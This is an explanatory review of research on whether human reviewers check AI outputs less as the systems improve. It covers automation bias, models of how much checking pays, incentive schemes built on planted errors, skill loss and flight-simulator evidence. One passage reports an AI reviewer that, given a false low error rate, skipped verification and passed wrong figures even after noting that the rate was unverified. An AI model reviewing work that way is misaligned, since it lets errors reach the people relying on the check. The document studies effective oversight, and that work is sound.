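# Do human overseers stop challenging AI systems as those systems grow more capable?

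## What counts as challenging an AI system, and when less of it is a problem

Human oversight of an AI system means checking what the system produces or does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk, including systems used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and education. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into monitoring and intervening. Both are necessary, because an overseer has to notice an error and be able to stop it. The usual worry about capable AI is that monitoring will lapse. A system that is nearly always right gives people little reason to object, and they may get out of the habit of checking it while it still makes errors.

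One example from Gaube and colleagues is a hospital where software searches head scans for bleeding in the brain. Suppose a radiologist reads each scan after the software has highlighted suspect regions and attached a probability. The two usually agree, but sometimes the software marks a harmless spot as a bleed or misses a real one, and the radiologist is supposed to notice and enter a different diagnosis. She is a *reviewer*, a person whose job is to check, approve or overrule what an AI system produces or does. Her disagreement is a *challenge*, which here means questioning, correcting, rejecting or overruling. An unmarked scan is also an output, since it amounts to a finding of "no bleed", and she can overrule that too.

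The worry is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She argued that operators do not effectively monitor a machine that has run acceptably for a long time, and that they lose the skills they would need to take over because they no longer use them. She also argued that people cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it weighs more factors, and weighs them faster, than they can. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She based her argument on earlier research and plant practice and reported no new experiment.

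### Counting challenges and counting missed errors

The *challenge rate* is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that reviewers challenge. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they challenge. *Missed errors* are the wrong outputs that pass review, as a share of all outputs. Write p for the system's error rate and d for the detection rate, and

missed errors = p(1 − d).

For 1,000 outputs, three combinations work out as follows.

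| Error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 4% | 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 2% | 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |

If a system improves from 20% errors to 2% while its reviewers slip from catching 70% of errors to catching 30%, the reviewers have become much worse at their job and yet only 14 errors get through where 60 did before. If the system started at 4%, the same slip outweighs the improvement, and missed errors rise from 12 to 14. The break-even point is easy to find. When d falls from 70% to 30%, the share of errors that slip through rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a factor of about 2.3, so the error rate has to fall by more than that factor before the public is any better off. (Whether catching the remaining errors would repay the cost of looking for them is a further question.)

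The formula treats all misses as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. Harm can become less likely but more severe if an organisation gives riskier work to a system that has done well on easy work. Going from 60 misses to 14 reduces total harm only if the average miss becomes no more than about four times as harmful.

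Nobody can work out missed errors from the challenge rate alone. One reason is that reviewers also challenge outputs that are right. Let f be the share of right outputs that they wrongly challenge. Then

challenge rate = pd + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the scan software is wrong 20% of the time, and the radiologist catches 70% of its errors and wrongly objects to 5% of its correct readings. Over 1,000 scans she makes 180 challenges, 140 of them justified. If the developer cuts the error rate to 2% and she works as before, she makes 63 challenges and misses 6 errors. If the error rate instead stays at 20% but she becomes less vigilant, catching 21.5% of the errors and objecting to 2.5% of the correct readings, she again makes 63 challenges, 43 of them justified, but misses 157 errors. A manager who tracks only the number of challenges would see the same fall in both cases.

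Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way of analyzing such cases, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the *criterion*, how much evidence of error the person wants before objecting. The radiologist who slackened has changed in both respects. She objects less readily, and her sensitivity has dropped from about 2.2 to 1.2 on the theory's usual scale. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), most studies of human–AI work report accuracy and agreement with the AI, which don't show whether the criterion has changed.

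It can be sensible for a reviewer to shift her criterion. In the mathematical model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral criterion works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, while leaning towards acceptance improves the results when the AI is more accurate. Leaning this way lowers both the detection rate and the number of mistaken objections, so a falling detection rate does not prove that anything has gone wrong. A fall in sensitivity is harder to justify, because a less sensitive reviewer would do worse at any criterion, including a strict one she adopts when the stakes are high.

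### Automation bias, complacency and habituation

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or trust its lack of a warning, even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of AI advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which adds that people use the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. This can lead to a *commission error*, in which someone acts on wrong machine advice, as when the radiologist orders treatment for a bleed that the software marked but the scan does not show. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

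*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with a program that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed prescribing errors that the program had not flagged and acted on warnings that were clinically wrong, but they made far fewer errors when the warnings were correct. Relying on the program caused both the harm and the benefit, so telling people to rely on it less is poor advice unless they can tell which warnings to doubt.

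More challenges do not always mean more checking. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, describes a novice who puts off reporting a patient's slow decline because "the system did not flag anything", which is an omission error. It also describes a nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alarms, dismisses the next one by reflex. By the definitions above, each dismissal counts as a challenge, so her challenge rate would be high. Her case supports the recommendation in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) that auditors read correction rates together with the time spent on reviews, the reasons given and a close look at individual cases.

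*Complacency* means checking a machine less often than its real error rate warrants. A reviewer who opens one output in fifty may be complacent if the system errs one time in ten, but reasonable if it errs one time in a million. Diagnosing complacency therefore requires knowing the error rate and having some view of how much checking that rate warrants. *Habituation* is a decline in attention caused by repetition, whether or not the system has improved. It can make a reviewer complacent, but so can a wrong belief about the system, and the two causes need different remedies.

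### Three things "more capable" can mean

A more capable system may make fewer errors for an overseer to catch. Less challenge is easiest to defend when the reason is greater *reliability*, meaning how often the system is right on the task at hand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI that does AI research, lists greater reliability among the ways the demand for oversight could fall.

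A system may also have a better *reputation*, meaning that reviewers believe it is reliable because of its record, its name or what someone has told them. Reputation can change suddenly with no change in the error rate. A hospital that tells its staff that the new version of the scan software outperforms specialists changes what they believe, regardless of how the software performs with that hospital's own scanners and patients. Reputation can also lag behind improvements, as when reviewers still distrust a system for faults that its developer fixed long ago. Some of a system's reputation comes from how its output looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

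The work also tends to get longer and harder to check as systems take on more. Mitchell and colleagues trace the change from older systems that gave a single prediction or risk score, to language models that write long text or code with no single right answer to compare it with, to agents that carry out many steps on their own and produce intermediate material faster than anyone can review it. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), gives some reason to think that difficulty matters in its own right. It found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complex to verify, whereas the prevailing view is that the bias comes from juggling several tasks. However, the evidence it reviewed was patchy, and few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with a control group. The prescribing experiment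 found no effect of task complexity, so whether difficulty alone matters is still an open question.

A reviewer's detection rate can fall when errors become harder to find, even if she is as careful as ever. Suppose a system makes 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Her detection rate is 94 out of 120, or 78%. The next version makes no obvious errors and the same number of subtle ones. If she reviews it just as carefully, her detection rate drops to 20%, even though the number of missed errors falls from 26 to 16. It would be wrong to read the lower rate as a sign of inattention, because it fell only because the developer eliminated the obvious errors.

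These changes often happen together. A new model may be more accurate, have a famous name and write reports three times as long. A study that compares reviewers before and after the model's arrival cannot show which of these changes affected their behaviour.

### Time, workload and repetition

People can also challenge a system less when the system has not changed. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A reviewer may therefore challenge less in the second hour of a shift than in the first, even if the software and the reviewer's opinion of it stay the same.

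Workload and repetition are easy to confuse as reasons why people ignore alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) treated them as rival explanations for ignored medical alerts. One was overload, from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of picking out the informative alerts. The other was desensitisation, from seeing the same alert repeatedly. The distinction matters because a hospital can address overload with more staff or fewer alerts per person, but hiring could leave desensitisation unchanged. On workload, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of medication safety, describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than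 10. The study looked at a single point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own reports, so it cannot show that the alerts caused the overriding.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over. Only the first of these conditions depends on how good the system is.

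### What a study would have to vary and measure

To test whether growing capability itself makes people challenge a system less than they should, an experimenter would have to independently vary the system's real error rate, what reviewers believe about it, and the length or difficulty of its work. Time on task, workload and the number of outputs already reviewed would have to stay equal across groups. The groups would also have to review some of the same wrong outputs. Then, if reviewers used to a reliable system missed an error that reviewers of an unreliable one caught, the difficulty of the error could not explain the difference.

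The experimenter also has to know which outputs are wrong. They can then count detections, mistaken objections and missed errors, and weigh the misses by the harm they would do. Recording how long reviewers spend and which evidence they open helps to show whether they looked and missed an error or never looked. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe roughly this kind of test for the AI Act. Overseers monitor a system for a set period, and testers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The paper contrasts this with a checklist on which an auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that staff have been warned about automation bias. The checklist is much cheaper, but an auditor who uses it may assume that oversight is effective without testing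 it.

Such a test is harder to run on a good system because there are fewer errors to catch. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 reviewed outputs contain about 20 errors, so an observed detection rate of 30% would have a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Researchers can add *planted errors*, which are known mistakes inserted into the work, but enough of them will raise the error rate that reviewers see and so change the behavior being studied.

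Most records from real workplaces hold far less than this, often only what people approved. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines how programmers' approval of AI-written code changes with experience, and gives three explanations that would each fit a rising approval rate. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the code deserves more trust; a growing backlog may be pushing them towards approval; or they may have stopped looking closely after a run of good experiences. Records of how much reviewers comment can make one explanation more likely than another. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the code got better, and they acknowledge that if it did, the rise in approvals would be rational.

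## Theory: why checking should fall as errors become rare

Checking takes time, and that time buys less as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer can either check an output or pass it unread. As before, p is the chance that the output is wrong. Let s be the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, L the loss she avoids by finding it, and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p · s · L > c.

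With L = $500, s = 0.8 and c = $10, checking pays only while the error rate p exceeds 2.5%. At an error rate of 5%, a $10 check avoids $20 of losses on average, but at 1% it avoids only $4. Higher stakes lower this cut-off, so if a missed error costs $50,000, checking pays until the error rate drops to 0.025%, or one output in 4,000.

A reviewer who follows this rule may miss more errors after the system improves. Suppose she catches 80% of errors when she checks. At a 3% error rate, she checks everything and misses 6 errors in 1,000 outputs. If the rate falls to 2%, she stops checking and misses all 20, more than three times as many. Stopping is still the correct choice because it costs less overall. At 2%, checking would cost $10 per output and leave $2 of expected losses, for a total of $12, while not checking leaves $10 of expected losses.

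Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist who studied how operators watch instruments, argued in the early 2000s that researchers were too quick to call such behaviour complacent. Operators have to divide their attention, so they should rarely look at an instrument that rarely goes wrong. Even an operator who divides her attention as well as possible will miss some faults, so a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. She is complacent only if she looked less often than she should have. In the example, a reviewer who checks nothing is complacent at an error rate of 3% but not at 2%.

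Moray's standard is hard to apply because someone has to put a figure on L. If a missed error costs the employer $500 and a patient far more, the same reviewer may be checking enough for the employer but too little for the patient. Measuring p also takes checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how much time AI saves, applies a standard statistical rule. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some level x, an auditor needs about 3/x outputs in a row without an error. For the 2.5% cut-off, that means about 120 error-free outputs in a row on the same kind of work. Strictly, the count should start again whenever the developer changes the system.

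### Choosing how long to check

Reviewers can also skim, or check a few points and stop. Lijo models this by treating a check as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that she misses costs someone L minutes later. Checking pays only when the error rate is above

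p* = κ/(L − R),

and above that level the best checking time is V = κ ln(p/p*). In Lijo's example an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and costs ten hours if it gets through, so p* is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results for a reviewer who always chooses the best checking time:

| Error rate | Checking time | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
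| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

The detection rate falls steeply even though the reviewer judges perfectly and loses none of her skill. Until the error rate drops below p*, improving the system speeds up her work but doesn't reduce the number of errors she misses. Making errors quicker to find would lower p* and so reduce that number.

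The rate of missed errors stays constant at 0.85% only if the reviewer commits to a checking time in advance and the search follows the exponential curve. If she stops at the first error she finds, the rate is 0.60% when the system errs 30% of the time and 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time, so slightly more errors get through when the system is better. Under other search curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate.

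Lijo's model also explains why organisations may want to cut checking even when it is worthwhile. The time people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking limits how much AI can speed up their work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well AI does professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a finished one. An organisation that reviews every output can therefore work at most 3.7 times as fast as before on these tasks, even if the AI answers instantly. A manager who wants a larger speedup has to shorten reviews or skip some.

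### Paying people to look for rare errors

So far the reviewer has weighed the cost of checking against the whole loss. An employee bears c herself, as effort, while most of L falls on her employer or the public. Her employer usually cannot see how hard she looks and so may pay for results. Suppose she earns a bonus for each output that turns out to be right and nothing for one that turns out to be wrong. A check raises the chance of a right output by only p·s, so she will make the effort only if the bonus is at least c/(p·s). With s = 0.8 and c = $10 as before:

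| Error rate | Loss avoided per check | Bonus needed per right output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 | $125 |
| 2.5% | $10 | $500 |
| 1% | $4 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | $12,500 |

The bonus grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, and the employer has to pay it on nearly every output, because nearly every output is right. Compared with paying nobody and accepting every output unread, the scheme is worth its price only when the error rate is above about 17%. Between 2.5% and 17%, checking is worth the effort, but an employer who has to pay for it this way is better off with no checking.

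Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton business school, call the problem the human–AI contracting paradox. A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It might limit or delay its use of AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends systems that are predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. The arithmetic above supports this advice. Suppose a system errs 1% of the time, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of its outputs. Reviewers can then safely skip the rest. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a $10 check avoids $40 of losses on average, and the bonus needed drops from $1,250 to $125.

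*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that pay schemes based only on the accuracy of the results have the same problem. These include spot checks of random samples, prizes for high overall accuracy, and pay that depends on agreement with other reviewers. When errors are rare, even great effort barely changes the accuracy of the final work, so pay has to rise more and more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. The proven limit is weaker for more complicated schemes. With a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the payment must grow at least as fast as log(1/p), which is much slower but still has no ceiling.

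The proof covers only a single payment rule that must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer may be able to do better by changing the rule as the system improves, for example by rewarding longer and longer runs without an error. The model also rules out negative pay. Heavy fines for missed errors could motivate reviewers cheaply, since they would rarely be imposed, but an employer might struggle to recruit anyone on those terms. Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer cares only about money and effort. A doctor who cares about her patients already bears part of L, so she needs a smaller bonus.

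Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which they call sentinel tasks, and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Suppose that 5% of the outputs contain a planted error. With the figures used above, a bonus of $250 gives the reviewer an expected $10 for each output she checks, which just covers her effort. The employer pays the same $10 per output whether the system itself errs 1% of the time or 0.01%. The bonus motivates the reviewer, but it cannot make checking worthwhile for the employer if it wasn't already. At a 1% error rate, the employer would be paying $10 per output to avoid $4 of losses.

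The remedy works only if reviewers cannot recognise a planted error without doing the checking the employer wants. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the system's past mistakes, which look natural but may be scarce, or altering correct outputs, which is easier but may produce unnatural errors. They also assume that all reviewers respond to effort and money in the same known way, and that reviewers know how often the employer plants errors. In their experiments, on survey and protein data, they calculate reviewers' effort from a formula. The results show that the method could make a labelling budget go further if people behaved as the formula predicts, but the experiments don't test whether people do.

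### Misjudging the system

The models above assume that the reviewer knows the error rate. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, examine what happens when she misjudges it. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among projects. She spends a set time starting each project, and the AI then attempts it and fails with probability p. She reviews the result for t hours, which repairs a failure with probability 1 − e^(−t), so the project succeeds with probability 1 − p·e^(−t). Longer reviews make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects.

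Qi and Wang write p as e^(−αS), where S is the scale of the AI system and α is how much scale helps with the task. The worker knows S, since she can see which model she is using, but may be wrong about α. If she is right about α, she reviews less as the AI improves, finishes more projects, and never ends up with fewer successes. If she overestimates α by enough, a better AI can leave her with fewer successes than a worse one, and even fewer than with no AI.

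Suppose each project takes an hour to start and she has 100 hours. Without AI, she does best by spending about 70 minutes on each project after the first hour, and about 32 projects succeed. With an AI that she knows fails 80% of the time, she reviews each project for about 49 minutes and gets about 36 successes. If she thinks the same AI fails only 40% of the time, in the model she skips reviewing altogether, starts 100 projects, and 20 succeed. Underestimating the AI is less dangerous. She spends too long on each project and gains less than she could, but a better AI never makes her results worse.

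Qi and Wang give several reasons why such misjudgements could last, even when most of her projects are failing. People use the same AI for many different tasks, so their experience is a poor guide to any one of them, and new models arrive before they have learned the limits of the old ones. They may also find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. These reasons are more convincing for a system that fails once in 500 tasks than for one that fails four times in five.

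In this model, overconfidence stops mattering once the AI is good enough, because even a well-informed worker would then stop reviewing. That conclusion assumes a failed project is merely worthless rather than harmful. If failures can injure someone or lose a lot of money, reviewing remains worthwhile at much lower error rates, and overconfidence about a very good system can still do damage.

Lijo's model does include the later cost of a missed error, and in it too overestimating the system is worse than underestimating it. A reviewer who thinks that the error rate is a tenth of what it is saves about 12 minutes per draft in Lijo's example but lets through ten times as many errors. Counting the time it takes to deal with those errors, she loses 33.5 minutes per draft. If she thinks that the error rate is ten times what it is, she loses only 7. (The figure for overestimating assumes an error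 rate high enough that even the overconfident reviewer does some checking.)

Lijo tested some of these predictions, but with AI reviewers rather than human ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, reviewed short financial briefs drafted by a smaller Anthropic model, some of which contained a planted wrong figure. Sonnet could look up each of a brief's nine lines in company filings. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes of work and a missed error as a loss of ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile when the error rate was above 4.5%. When Lijo gave Sonnet the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, as the theory predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or all nine lines, rather than adjusting its effort gradually. At a 2% error rate it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews, and at rates of 10% or more it checked all nine lines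 every time.

In another part of the experiment, Lijo told the AI reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. The reviewer then made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it let none through. It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so wrong figures got through only when it hadn't looked up such a line. Adding a warning that the system's track record was unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% rate was unverified but still made no lookups.

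The experiment shows that a language model roughly follows explicit costs stated in its instructions. A person at work is not given such costs, gets tired, and may care about things the theoretical model leaves out. The experiment also could not test whether missed errors stay constant as a system improves, because a full check caught every planted error.

### Losing the skill to check

People can also become worse at finding errors, which lowers s. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much of the work to route through a person when the AI does it better. Let h be the share of the work in which she takes an active part, and π the probability that the AI fails and she has to do the task alone. She learns at a rate φ by being involved when failures occur, and loses skill at a rate γ when she leaves the work to the AI. For someone less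 skilled than the AI, the change in skill is proportional to

φπh − γ(1 − h).

Her skill stays constant when this is zero, which happens when

h = γ/(φπ + γ).

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) uses φ = 0.60 and γ = 0.55 for software development. With these values, if the AI fails 30% of the time, the overseer has to engage with 0.55/(0.18 + 0.55), or 75%, of the work to keep her skill. If it fails 10% of the time, the share rises to 0.55/(0.06 + 0.55), or 90%. A more reliable AI gives her fewer failures to learn from, so she has to take part in more of the remaining work. Bauer's own figure for radiology, also with a 10% failure rate, is 92% because he assumes different rates of learning and forgetting. He chose these rates as rough orders of magnitude, partly from a colonoscopy study whose causal interpretation other researchers dispute, so the percentages illustrate the formula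 and are not estimates for real professions.

The result depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Bauer calculates that if checking a correct output taught half as much as dealing with a failure, the share for radiology would fall from 92% to 67%. It would still rise as the AI became more reliable, but more slowly. If checking a correct output taught just as much, reliability would not affect the share. The model also assumes that everyone notices a failure and that the person then takes over. A hidden error gives her no such practice unless she finds it, so π is not the same as p.

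Singh and colleagues find that a firm whose workers cannot easily leave will offer less engagement as the AI becomes more reliable, because it expects to need their skill less often. The share a worker gets therefore falls even as the share she needs rises. If firms compete for workers who want to build their skills, greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. A reviewer who checks less because errors are rare may lose skill, which would make checking even less worthwhile. If s falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the first example, the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile doubles from 2.5% to 5%.

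### Predictions that data could refute

If reviewers weigh costs against benefits, how much they check should depend on the cost of a missed error as much as on the error rate. With the figures used at the start, if a system errs 1% of the time, they should check none of its outputs when a missed error costs $500 and all of them when a missed error costs $50,000. If reviewers check equally little in both cases, their behavior does not fit the model.

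Lijo predicts that each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts checking time by the same number of minutes, as long as checking is still worthwhile. Going from 30% to 3% would save as much time as going from 3% to 0.3%. Missed errors should meanwhile stay level, but fall if the outputs become easier to check. A study of well-informed reviewers would count against this prediction if missed errors fell in proportion to the error rate while checking was still worthwhile.

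In these models, trust reduces how much people check, but not how well they spot errors when they do. Two reviewers who examine the same wrong output for the same time should be equally likely to catch the error, even if only one trusts the system. If the trusting reviewer is less likely to catch it, trust must also affect how people interpret the evidence, and getting them to spend longer would only partly help.

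Yin and colleagues' theory implies that a fixed bonus for accuracy will lose its effect as a system improves, while a bonus for catching planted errors will keep people catching real ones. The bonus for planted errors would fail if reviewers learned to recognize those errors and looked only for them. The skill-loss model predicts that people who take part in the same share of the work will lose more skill when the AI is more reliable. Testing them without the AI would show whether this happens and whether checking correct outputs is enough to keep them in practice.

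Under these models, a reviewer has no reason to check less in the second hour than in the first if her skill, the stakes, the cost of a check and her beliefs about the system stay the same. A decline under those conditions would point to habituation. The models also treat s as independent of p. If people are worse at noticing rare errors even when they look for them, detection rates will fall faster than the models predict.

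## Flight simulators and monitoring tasks

Since the early 1990s, aviation psychologists have measured what people miss when they monitor a machine. Simulators suit this work because experimenters can decide when the machine fails and count how many failures people notice, which is possible in few workplaces. The machines in these experiments are simple, often a routine that monitors a few gauges and alerts the person at the controls when one goes out of range. That person is still reviewing the machine's output, which includes the absence of an alert.

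### Steady machines and changing ones

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a desktop flight simulation in which they simultaneously did a manual tracking task, managed fuel, and monitored a system that an automatic routine was also monitoring. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, either stayed constant at a high or low level through four 30-minute sessions or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

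After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with a changing one. The experiment mainly compared constant performance with changing performance, whatever the level, though later papers often cite it as evidence that reliable machines make people complacent. Over a whole session, the changing routine failed more often than the consistently good one and less often than the consistently bad one, so the number of failures cannot by itself explain the result. Fatigue cannot explain it either, since both groups had worked for the same time. A more likely explanation is that people never settle on a view of a machine whose performance keeps changing.

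When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures, so in the busier condition they lacked spare attention. Whether that counts as complacency depends on Moray's question of how often an ideal operator with the same other tasks would have checked for failures.

A routine that fails several times in half an hour is unreliable by the standards of real aircraft. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people on a machine that failed only once, and found that they were more likely to miss the failure late in a session than early in it. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. The more reliable the system, the more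 people trusted it and the worse they monitored it, and the impairment was severe at realistic levels of reliability. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was poorest on the most mentally demanding displays.

This is the closest these simulators come to a direct test of whether better machines get less scrutiny, and here they did. The reason is harder to establish because reliability, trust and the rarity of failures all rose together. An operator who had correctly learned that the system seldom failed would also trust it more and look at it less. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a doctoral thesis on what appear to be the same two studies, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. That is a correlation,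 and some other difference between people may explain it.

### Wrong and missing advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a fallible computer assistant with students who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the design and scores in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone.

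Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it was right on 88, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways. They also said that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so a student who checked them would have known to trust them over the aid.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
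|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Students without the aid had no wrong instruction to follow, and the published totals imply that they got credit for all six of those events. On the silent events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing, for both groups.)

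Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, which shows that having the aid caused most of these omission errors. Commission errors, in which students obeyed a wrong instruction, were even more common, averaging 3.9 out of a possible 6. Only one student obeyed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Across both kinds of failure, the aid was wrong 12% of the time and students caught 47% of its errors, so missed errors made up 6.4% of all its outputs.

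Over all 100 events in the experiment, students with the aid scored five points higher than those without it, because the aid prevented about 11 mistakes when it was right and caused about 6 when it was wrong. According to the published abstract, students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping overall once it was wrong about 20% of the time. With a more reliable aid, users could be much less attentive than these students and still do better than they would without it.

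The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated it, so over-trust, in the sense of overestimating its reliability, does not explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students guessed 81%, and they were just as pessimistic about how often its instructions were right. Still, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility obeyed more (0.66). These figures cover only 39 students, who filled in the questionnaire afterwards and may have been describing what they had just done.

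Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than the others, and they found the work just as difficult. Neglecting the gauges might have been sensible if the attention saved had improved their flying.

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested whether having another person present helps. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, students missed 1.9 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.3 of the wrong instructions, and neither number was significantly lower for pairs. Each co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. An on-screen prompt to verify made no difference either, and teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced only commission errors.

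*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots, who might care more about their performance than undergraduates flying for course credit. The pilots were trained on modern computerised cockpits, and in simulated flights with the same kinds of failure they made both omission and commission errors. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked more and erred less. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A reviewer who sincerely reports having seen confirming evidence may therefore be wrong, which is a reason to record what reviewers look at as well as asking them.

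*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this literature, also concludes that both experts and novices are susceptible to complacency and that simple practice does not cure it.

Later simulator work suggests that some people act on wrong advice because they skip part of the checking, while others see the contradictory reading but discount it or don't take it in. The economic models of checking cover only the skipping, and making people open the evidence would not help with the other two problems. The same work found that a failure changes trust more than a correct recommendation does, so people using a machine that rarely fails have few occasions to correct their trust in it.

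### When the machine does more of the work

Researchers use the term *degree of automation* for how much of a job a machine does, regardless of how often it is right. The degree rises as the machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, then to choosing an action and carrying it out. It also rises when the machine has more authority within any one of these stages. Hospital software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the treatment through an automatic pump, and it could be right 95% of the time in each case. An AI system that used to suggest a line of code and now writes and runs a whole program has a higher degree of automation, whether or not its error rate has changed.

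A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how closely the rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (identical orders). While the machine worked, more automation went with better performance (+0.51). When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, more automation went with worse performance (−0.34), and people also tended to have a poorer grasp of what was going on (−0.29). Workload fell only slightly on average as automation increased, and it rose strongly in two experiments.

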